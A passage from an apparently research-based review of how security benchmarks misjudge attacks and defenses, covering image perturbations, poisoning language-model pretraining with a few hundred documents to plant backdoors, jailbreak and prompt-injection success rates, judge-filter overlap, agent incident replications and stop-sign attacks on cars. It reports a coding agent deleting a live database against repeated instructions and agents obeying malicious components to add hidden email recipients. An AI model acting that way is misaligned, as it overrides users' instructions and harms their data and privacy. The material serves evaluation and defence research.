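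Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST's handwritten digits to test how much this matters. They changed digits within a budget of 0.3 or 0.4, some with an algorithm and some by hand in an image editor, and asked 40 people to label the results. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Label changed, algorithm | Label changed, by hand |
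|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The test at 0.4 is different from the test at 0.3, because a person with an image editor can turn nearly all of the digits into other digits at 0.4, compared with about a quarter at 0.3.

One defense came with a correct mathematical proof that the model would give the original label to at least 87% of test digits, whatever an attacker did within a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm altered, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

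The ranking of defenses also flips. A defense called Binary-ABS scored 60% in the standard test at a budget of 0.4. But on digits whose labels the algorithm had changed at that budget, Binary-ABS agreed with people 8% of the time, compared with 51% for a network with no defense. A higher score at a given budget can therefore come from ignoring changes that matter. Because these digits are a selected group, the figures do not show that having no defense is better overall.

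The plausible range of ε has an upper limit, because the test stops making sense once the allowed changes often alter the right answer. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for automated robustness testing, tests ten defenses from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at maximum-norm budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, along with budgets in two other norms. Testing several budgets is good practice, but 0.3 is too high for this purpose. It lets an attacker move each color value by up to 76 steps, and earlier research found that 25 steps can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. A ranking that flips between 0.01 and 0.05 would be much more worrying than one that flips at 0.3.

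The lower end has no such natural limit. One would have to come from a real attacker who could make only small changes, and researchers have had little success finding such an attacker.

### 250 documents

Critics usually object that an arbitrary ε describes an attacker no one has encountered. In data poisoning research, the problem was that an inherited number made attacks look harder than they were.

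Language models learn mostly from web text during pretraining, the first stage of training. An attacker who publishes poisoned pages may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more poisoned documents, which made attacks on larger models seem less practical.

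In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead, at 100, 250 or 500. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

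Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

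The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The old and new assumptions compare as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
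| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A defender who relied on the 0.1% assumption would have overestimated the number of documents this attack needs against the largest model by a factor of about 620. The overestimate grows with model size, so the assumption made the largest models look safest even though its error was greatest for them.

Souly and colleagues also used an arbitrary threshold in their experiment, counting an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity (improbability) of the model's output by more than 50. The increases were above 200 for every model size, so a threshold of 100 or 150 would not change the conclusion.

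They found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training, where they planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 should not become the next inherited number, though it easily could. The main experiment tested only three amounts, so the true threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The backdoors were also simple. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and no experiment tested whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

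### What follow-up work found in 2026

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would get there, using simulated comments so as not to poison anything real. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages then got through the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplied together, these give

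$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Placing the 155,000 documents implied by the older assumption would mean trying more than 100 million pages. The attack therefore looks either manageable for a small group or close to impossible, depending on the choice of unit.

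Even the lower figure depends on what counts as an attempt. Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, so an attacker could skip them. If only pages with comment sections count, the same arithmetic gives about 6,300, provided that a crawler visits those pages and their sites accept the comments.

Some developers have another language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish poison, the kind used in the 250-document experiment, but kept about two thirds of the false claims they had planted.

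A more harmful backdoor seems to need more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. When the trigger was a rare string of characters and 0.1% of the text was poison, the attack worked on 20.0% of prompts against a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked on 1.4%.

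Those 2,500 short documents totaled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than in the 250-document experiment. So a similar amount of poison produced gibberish reliably but harmful commands only rarely. The exact numbers mean little, because both figures come from single training runs and a run with 20 times as much poison as the weakest one did slightly worse, at 0.8%.

With a more ordinary trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts at a 0.1% share. Hu and colleagues did not test this trigger at lower shares, so nobody knows how few documents it needs. Their percentages also depend on how many attempts they chose to allow. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any attempt produced a bad command. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts could mean a rate as low as 8% per attempt. They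 argue that an attacker who can reach many users needs to succeed only once, which is a good reason to allow many attempts but doesn't justify choosing exactly 32.

For some attacks, the share of training data that is poisoned does seem to be a better measure than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave models a hidden liking for Catholicism by fine-tuning them on short answers with every detectable reference to it filtered out. When 40% of the examples were poisoned, 2,000 poisoned examples worked as well as 4,000. The share also matters when an attacker only wants to make a model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on ordinary text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

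A trigger is a narrow lesson that clean text seldom contradicts, which may be why a fixed number of examples can teach it. A general preference, or general quality, may depend more on the overall balance of the training data. This explanation is speculative. Even if it is wrong, anyone who estimates the risk of poisoning should test both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data for the particular behavior they fear, because neither measure can be safely assumed from earlier work.

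### Counting queries

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by the number of queries, or inputs the attacker submits before succeeding. Queries are easy to count and compare, but the count leaves out other effort and expenses. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% did not mention economics in any form.

The four teams that succeeded in the 2021 phishing contest show how much this can matter.

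| Place | Queries | Finished on | Known about the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 42 | Two people, editing by hand |
| 2 | 343 | Day 41 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | Day 12 | One person, editing by hand |
| 4 | 9,982 | Between days 17 and 42 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners' attack used about half as many queries as the third-placed attack and 3% as many as the fourth-placed one, but the third-placed entrant finished a month before the winners. The fourth-placed team may have spent the least effort, though nobody recorded its hours.

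A rough calculation shows when the winners' approach would be the cheaper one. Let $c$ be the cost of a query and $w$ the cost of one person's work for a day, and treat every calendar day as a working day. The winners then spent $320c + 84w$, and the third-placed entrant spent $608c + 12w$. The winners come out ahead only if

$$288c > 72w, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \frac{w}{4}.$$

A single query would have to set the attacker back by more than a quarter of a day's work. That could be true for an attacker who loses an account that was hard to get after every failed attempt, but that figure is far too high for one with free access to a detector.

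The figure of 84 days is surely too high. The winners submitted nothing until day 31, and there is no record of what they did before then. If the two of them worked fewer than 12 days combined, they beat the third-placed entrant on both measures. The ranking by total cost therefore depends on how many days they worked, which nobody recorded.

The query counts also partly reflect the contest. Once the public scoreboard showed 608 queries, any team that wanted to win had to use fewer. Apruzzese and colleagues think that without this target, the top two teams would probably not have cut their queries as much. The winners had originally planned to copy the detectors, which might have taken them less human effort.

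This affects how much a defender gains by limiting queries. A limit of 500 would have stopped the third and fourth attacks as the teams carried them out, and a paper that measured an attacker's effort in queries could report that the limit defeats half of the successful attackers. But the top two teams had already shown that attackers spend more time on each query when queries are scarce. The limit would make an attack take more time, and a phisher whose pages earn well may be willing to spend it.

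## Defenses that pass the benchmark while incidents continue

The third warning sign is that a defense does well on its benchmark while the incidents it should prevent keep happening. For example, a query limit could stop half of the successful attackers in a contest and still leave a company with as much phishing as before. This sign is easy to notice but hard to interpret, because it has two different causes. The benchmark's rules may describe real attackers correctly, while the attacks researchers ran under those rules were too weak. Or the attacks may have been about as strong as the rules allow, while real attackers do something the rules leave out.

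A benchmark usually reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches the goal that the test defines. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the rules permit, and let $s^*(A)$ be the success rate of the best possible attack within them. Researchers can only run some particular attack $a$, so what they measure is a lower bound:

$$s(a) \le s^*(A).$$

Evaluators can tell the two causes apart by strengthening the attack without changing the rules. If the defense's score collapses, the original evaluation was at fault, and whether the rules are right is still unknown. If the score holds and incidents continue, the threat model is the most likely cause.

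Even many failed attacks don't prove that a defense is secure, because a single successful one would show that it can fail. A steady score is therefore only as meaningful as the effort put into the attacks. A stronger attack must also leave the correct answer for each image unchanged, and some images attacked at a budget of 8/255 don't meet that condition.

### Defenses that fell inside their own rules

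Image classification has the clearest record of the first cause. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood attackers with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues kept each paper's rules, including its perturbation budget, and changed only the attack. They defeated six defenses completely and a seventh in part.

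All seven defenses made the slope that projected gradient descent follows impossible to compute or useless as a guide. Some passed the image through a processing step that has no slope, some added randomness, and others used such long computations that the slope shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. The attack then failed even though damaging changes within the budget still existed. Athalye and colleagues substituted an approximate slope for the missing one, averaged over the randomness, or rewrote the problem so that it had a usable slope. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the defenses, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. The defense by Mądry and colleagues, one of the two without this flaw, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, consistent with its paper's claim.

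By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted more than 18 defenses that passed their authors' own white-box evaluations but later proved ineffective. Their count probably includes some of the same seven. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later evaluations often broke defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the defense papers came out.

None of this shows whether real attackers make small changes to images. A company that deployed one of these defenses and then had incidents would have had no reason yet to blame the threat model, because the defense didn't work even against the attacker it was built for.

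### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

Some weak evaluations give themselves away. An attacker who gains knowledge or a larger budget can still do everything that was possible before, so the best attack available can't get worse. If every input in $A$ is also in $B$, then

$$s^*(A) \le s^*(B).$$

Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defense appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one. They treat any instance as evidence that the evaluation is incomplete. The stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can, so the evaluators must have failed to find its best attack.

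Athalye and colleagues list several comparisons that expose the problem in image research. Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, and single-step attacks should not beat multi-step ones. Random guessing within the limit on image changes should not find errors that a gradient search missed. Raising that limit should raise the success rate, and removing it should let the attack succeed every time, because the attacker can swap in a picture of something else. Readers can often make these checks from a paper's published results.

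The last check does not work for chatbots. No input is guaranteed to make a language model misbehave, so if an unlimited attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, the defense may be good or the attack may just be poor, as automated attacks on chatbots have often been.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then transformed by known jailbreaks. Across all eight, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

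An attacker who knows some jailbreaks can still send the plain request, so someone attacking one of those three models would do at least as well as the figure measured without jailbreaks. The lower figure therefore describes the chosen jailbreaks better than it describes the model's resistance. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the transformed requests, that they may have recognized the look of a jailbreak and refused regardless of the request, or that the scoring software may have made mistakes. Genuine robustness is also possible, but it would explain a gap near zero more easily than a negative one.

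### Repeated and adaptive attacks on language models

The jailbreaks in that benchmark were a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks that researchers reuse to score many systems. Static sets take little effort to use and make results comparable, but they go stale because developers can train a model or tune a filter to block the attacks in them. Researchers can instead use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the particular defense being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language model defenses with adaptive attacks and got success rates above 90% against most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them.

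Repeating an attack is an even simpler way to strengthen it. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

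These figures also suggest that the model's weakness was uneven. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{10} \approx 86\%$$

of the time, which is already more than the model's rate after 200. Some of the tested situations were probably easy to exploit while others held out however often the attacker tried. A benchmark that allowed one attempt would give no hint of this.

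Defenses outside the model can also fail even when every action complies with their rules. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents involving AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what actions to take, and tested five current models on them. One kind of defense checked each action against fixed rules, such as a list of allowed addresses or a spending cap. Across the five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions with these checks in place, or 4%. Wang and colleagues then rewrote some of the attacks to get around the checks, often by changing only the form of the forbidden action. Harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions with the rewritten attacks, or 28%. They rewrote attacks for fewer than half of the defended incidents, so the two percentages cover different mixes of cases, but the gap is large enough that the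 4% figure is a poor guide to how often an attacker who takes the checks into account would succeed.

### A judge that resembles the defense

A defense can also look better than it is because of how researchers score it. Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, because the decision takes judgment and people are slow. Rando and colleagues warn that a defense whose output filter works like the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective, since both will miss the same harmful answers.

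Suppose 1,000 attacks on an undefended model produce 300 harmful answers, and the judge recognizes 80% of harmful answers. Two companies each add a filter that blocks 80% of the harmful answers. The first company uses the judge model itself as its filter, while the second uses a different model whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

| | No filter | Filter identical to the judge | Unrelated filter |
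|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that get out | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful answers the judge counts | 240 | 0 | 48 |
| Reported attack success rate | 24% | 0% | 4.8% |
| True attack success rate | 30% | 6% | 6% |

The filters are equally good, but the first one appears to have solved the problem. The first company's position is also worse than the table shows, because an attacker who discovers what its filter misses can push the true rate back toward 30% while the reported rate stays at zero.

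This kind of overlap can make the test for distinguishing the two causes unreliable. When researchers strengthen the attack and the score doesn't move, they would normally start to suspect the threat model, but here the judge may have mislabeled a successful attack as harmless. They should therefore have people read a sample of the answers the judge labeled harmless, ideally including answers to the strongest attacks.

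To guard against overlap, Maple and colleagues kept the models that made up their judge out of the group being tested. They also withheld the judge's exact configuration so that developers could not tune systems to score well with it. They compared judges with human labels on 859 responses. Nine people labeled the first 40 and agreed well on which were unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88, but a single person labeled the rest. Judges in this project also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.

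### When the score holds

The standard example of the second cause is the MNIST defense by Mądry and colleagues. Nobody had broken it with an attack its rules allowed, but it scored 0% against changes to the background. A stronger attack of the allowed kind would have shown little, because the rules excluded those changes.

The same thing could happen with check fraud. Researchers have suggested that a criminal might alter a check so that a bank's software reads a larger amount than the one written on it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that criminals already commit check fraud without fooling any machine learning system. The bank will also reverse the payment sooner if a teller looks at the check's image and sees that the amount doesn't match, so traditional forgery may work better for the criminal. A bank could perfect its software against these altered checks, confirm the result with the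 strongest attacks anyone can devise, and see no change in its fraud losses.

AI agents may now be the most important case, and their incidents often don't involve the attacker that the benchmark assumes. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database without being attacked, after the customer had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline as a routine bug fix in which the project's test suite used the same database as the live site, so running the tests wiped real records. The control differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

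They did the same for 95 other incidents. The table shows how often each model caused the reported harm when the danger came from untrusted instructions (mostly prompt injections) and when there was no attacker.

| Model | Untrusted instructions | No attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 29% |

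Rates in the controls were 1% or less. The most striking case is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused no harm in 138 sessions involving untrusted instructions but caused harm in about a quarter of the sessions with no attacker. A company that tested this model only for prompt injection would have seen good results and still been exposed to accidents like Replit's.

The low injection figures come from static tests. Twelve of the 43 replications with untrusted instructions rebuilt published exploits against commercial products, and these caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. A new adaptive attack might do much better, but that wouldn't affect the figures for incidents without an attacker. Those incidents contain no injected text, so a defense that looks for it can't prevent them, even if it would stop stronger injections.

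Few benchmarks would have detected this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared its catalog of 487 public reports with InjecAgent, a widely used agent benchmark. All 1,054 InjecAgent cases involve an attacker who plants instructions, while the catalog includes 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 such benchmarks and also found that they put too much weight on dangers from outside the agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a broader review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 81% test only risks their designers had defined in advance.

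### How incidents can double while a defense works

Incidents can continue even when nothing is wrong with the benchmark, because their number depends on how often attackers try as well as how often they succeed. If attackers make $N$ attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of incidents is $Np$.

Suppose a new defense cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 2% while the product's growing popularity increases attempts twentyfold.

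| | Attempts | Success rate | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| After, with the defense | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| After, without the defense | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |

Incidents have doubled, even though the defense is preventing 3,600 others. Whenever attempts grow more than tenfold, incidents will rise despite a tenfold improvement. Conversely, a useless defense will seem to work if attackers lose interest in the product.

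Defenders rarely know $N$, especially for products other than their own. They can more often find out what kind of incident occurred, so a more informative quantity is the share of incidents that fall inside the benchmark's attack class:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{incidents of the kind the benchmark tests}}{\text{all incidents the defense should help prevent}}.$$

If exposure to every kind of incident grows by the same factor, that growth alone doesn't change each kind's share of the total. If the product above also had 50 incidents of other kinds at the start, the kind the defense targets made up 200 of 250, or 80%. Twentyfold growth would turn the 50 into 1,000. Without the defense, the targeted kind's share would stay at 80%, or 4,000 of 5,000. With the defense, it would fall to 29%, or 400 of 1,400.

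Further work on the same attack class could also cut incidents by at most that 29%, because even a perfect defense would leave the other 1,000. If that class's share had stayed high, the company should have returned to its evaluation to look for stronger attacks, or checked whether growth in use explained the total.

The share can be low even when the threat model was originally correct. In this example, the benchmark described most of the incidents correctly at first, and the share fell because the defense worked. Distinguishing this from a benchmark whose attack never mattered requires a record of the share from before the defense was in place.

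### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database groups news reports and other public accounts of AI failures into incidents, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor based on news coverage. Kumar and colleagues built their registry because these general collections don't consistently record details such as what an agent had access to or what set it off.

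None of these collections is a random sample. A company that deletes its own database will notice at once, and its customers may too, but a victim whose agent forwarded a document to a stranger may never find out. Firms with well-run disclosure programs look worse than firms that say nothing. Hardly anyone reports an attack that a defense stopped, so the records contain failures but don't show how often defenses succeed.

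The share of records that involve real harm can vary considerably with the choice of sources. In the main group that Kumar and colleagues analyzed, 24% of 336 records involved real harm, and the rest were mostly vulnerabilities that researchers had reported or demonstrated. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the figure to 40%. The registry also counts a campaign with thousands of victims as one entry, the same as one person's lost files. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see these risks.

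Reports can also be wrong about the cause. In one case, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name, and found two that the source contradicted.

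Their catalog still gives the best estimate of prompt injection's share of incidents. It includes 72 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent did real harm outside research. Two of them, or 3%, were prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. Another ten entries are attack campaigns from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they detected and chose to publish. Even if all ten were injections, the share would be 12 out of 82, or 15%.

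Underreporting could make prompt injection's true share higher, but it would have to be severe for injections to account for half of all incidents. There would have to be 70 actual cases, not just the two on record, so an injection would have to be 35 times less likely than other incidents to reach the catalog. Silent data theft could conceivably go unreported that often, but that is a lot to assume without evidence.

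The 3% figure mixes two questions, though. The first is whether agents mostly harm people through attacks, and the 62 cases without an attacker suggest that they don't. The second, which is the one a threat model has to address, is whether the people who do attack agents use prompt injection. Only the ten cases with an attacker are relevant to that question, and two of them were injections. Ten cases are too few to support much of a conclusion, and relabeling could easily change the proportion. When a different AI model relabeled the 72 incidents, its labels differed from the originals on whether there was an attacker in six of them.

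### Attackers who take another route

A defense can also increase incidents outside the benchmark's class. Attackers who find one route blocked may take another, which criminologists call displacement. For example, spammers responded to text filters by putting their messages in images. The filters still worked on text, so a benchmark of text spam would have shown steady progress.

Users extend agents by installing components that other people have written, so an attacker can publish a malicious component instead of using prompt injection. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, malicious or altered components caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 28% for untrusted instructions. GPT-5.6-luna rarely obeyed injected text, but in every test of a component that secretly added a recipient to emails, it sent the email.

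This shows that the other route is open, but not that attackers have switched to it because injection got harder. Evidence of a switch would be a fall in injection incidents and a matching rise in incidents caused by untrusted components, soon after a defense came into use and among attackers with the same goal. The catalog's 21 untrusted-component incidents, which include researchers' demonstrations, are too few to show such a pattern. A switch can also leave defenders better off if the new route is harder for attackers, and publishing a component that people will install probably takes more work than planting text on a web page.

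### Matching scores with incidents in 2026

The most direct way to check for this sign would be to compare one product's benchmark scores with its incidents over the same months, but there seems to be no public series that does this. Developers publish scores, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. But incident records seldom contain the details needed to match them to such a result. Reports rarely include the model's name and version, according to Wang and colleagues, and for 390 of the 487 records in the registry by Kumar and colleagues, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed.

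The available totals are hard to interpret. In the catalog by Wang and colleagues, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker, most of them researchers' demonstrations, rose from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more dangerous, but more people may also have used them, and journalists may have paid closer attention. Part of the rise probably comes from AI companies publishing more about their own tests, since 28 of the catalog's 199 incidents happened in those tests.

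Replaying old incidents on new models avoids some of these problems, because the situation stays the same while the model changes. Across 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. Wang and colleagues refined eight published injection attacks on commercial products after their main runs. Five of these succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, while between zero and four succeeded against each of the five current models. Models seem to be improving at resisting known injections.

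These results estimate $p$, the chance of harm once an agent is in a dangerous situation, but not $N$, the number of times agents get into one. Scans for injections planted on web pages can help estimate part of $N$, though a developer's own logs would be a much better source. Developers could also use those logs to count how often an agent nearly deleted the wrong database with no attacker involved.

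## Attacks that work on a model but not on the deployed system

Benchmarks can exaggerate the effectiveness of attacks as well as defenses. Most published attack success rates measure how often altered inputs make a single model produce a wrong output. But an attacker wants a crash, a successful spam campaign or malware in somebody's inbox, and the rest of the product may prevent that even when the model fails.

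Let $F$ mean that the attack fools the model and $G$ that the attacker reaches the goal. Then

$$P(G) = P(F)\,P(G \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(G \mid \text{not } F).$$

A model-level test measures only $P(F)$, the probability that an attack fools the model. Using that number as the attacker's chance of success, $P(G)$, assumes that fooling the model is always enough, so $P(G \mid F) = 1$, and always necessary, so $P(G \mid \text{not } F) = 0$. Either assumption can be wrong. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that fooling a model does not always amount to penetrating the system around it, and proposes judging attacks by whether they violate the system's operational objective.

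To check for this problem, an evaluator defines the attack's goal as an event that people can observe without looking inside the model, then runs the attack against the whole product. The evaluator should count whole attempts, such as one drive past a sign or one email, not single video frames. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains that, for jailbreaks, how researchers combine individual attempts into one rate determines what the rate measures. The test also needs a control with unaltered input, because products sometimes fail without any attack.

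### Facebook's four layers

Papers on evading spam filters usually assume one classifier that examines the content, blocks or allows it, and lets the sender see the decision. The sender can then submit variants until one gets through. But on Facebook, someone who wants to post a pornographic image with a spam link has to get past four layers of defense, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta.

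| Layer | What it checks | Research assumption it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is acting | Attackers can send unlimited queries |
| Access | Whether the user has a legitimate account or access token | Anyone can submit an input |
| Activity | How the account behaves, such as how fast it acts and how it interacts with other users | Only the content matters |
| Application | Whether the content breaks a rule, such as the ban on nudity | None, since this is the classifier that papers usually attack |

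Another component then chooses a response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or do nothing for the moment. Spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Attackers therefore can't rely on seeing the model's decisions, which they need in order to learn from its answers. The layers also share information, so an account that looks somewhat fake, for example, may get a lower limit on how fast it can post.

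An image that fools the nudity classifier therefore gets a spammer past only part of the last layer. Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much each layer stops, so nobody outside the company can calculate the spammer's overall chances. Having many parts doesn't guarantee security, since the commercial phishing detector discussed earlier combined several classifiers and was still confused by blurred logos.

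Limits on attempts matter because attacks often take several tries. Evtimov and colleagues examined Microsoft's systems and found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even if they knew every component. They recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. A benchmark that allows retries without penalty can't measure how much such a cutoff would help.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

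In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five combinations of a published attack and an object detector. Each attack altered a stop sign to make the detector miss it. They printed the signs, filmed them from a road from 45 to 4 meters away, and measured how often each detector failed. They then simulated a car that missed stop signs at the same rates but also had software for tracking objects, planning and braking.

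The most effective of the five attacks had a 71.2% success rate against its detector, but none of them made the simulated car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph.

The 71.2% miss rate is an average over nine stretches of road, and little of it was due to the attack. This detector missed every stop sign more than 20 meters away, and its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, was 66.4%. Between 5 and 10 meters, it found the unaltered sign every time and the altered one 90% of the time.

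A car going 30 mph needs about 15 meters to brake. In every run, the tracking software had registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. The old attacks failed partly because their designers had never considered the rest of the car. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the sign's apparent size, the violation rate rose from zero to around 70%.

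### Four cars on a parking roof

Much of the same team then tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They chose the three sign-hiding attacks that had already worked physically against recognition models other than those used to build them, and had to reproduce all three because none had public code.

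One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Each of the three attacks came in two versions, computed on different public models, making 30 combinations in all. The team drove past each altered sign three times. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

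| Attack | Success rate against other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, two worked on all three drives and the other 28 had no effect on any drive. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted video frames and the new study counted drives.

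Both successful attacks were against stop sign recognition in the same car, the one that could read both kinds of sign. For someone attacking that car, the 6.67% figure is misleadingly low. An attacker who could borrow the same kind of car and test several signs might find one that works every time, although that sign would probably be useless against the other cars. FTE had the best record on research models, and its original paper reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, but the attack failed against all four cars.

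The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, including one the team didn't test. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, the speed limit on the parking roof. At that speed, a car starting 50 meters away has about 22 seconds to notice a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Hiding a sign may therefore be easier on a real road.

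### Every moment or any moment

The extra time matters because some of these cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its location, a design Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorization. The team parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, and hid it for 20 to 60 seconds before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign in every trial, whereas ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds.

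Once the car has stored a real sign, hiding it does nothing, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, because the car then stores the fake. Suppose there are $m$ such moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-p)^m.$$

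With ten moments, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
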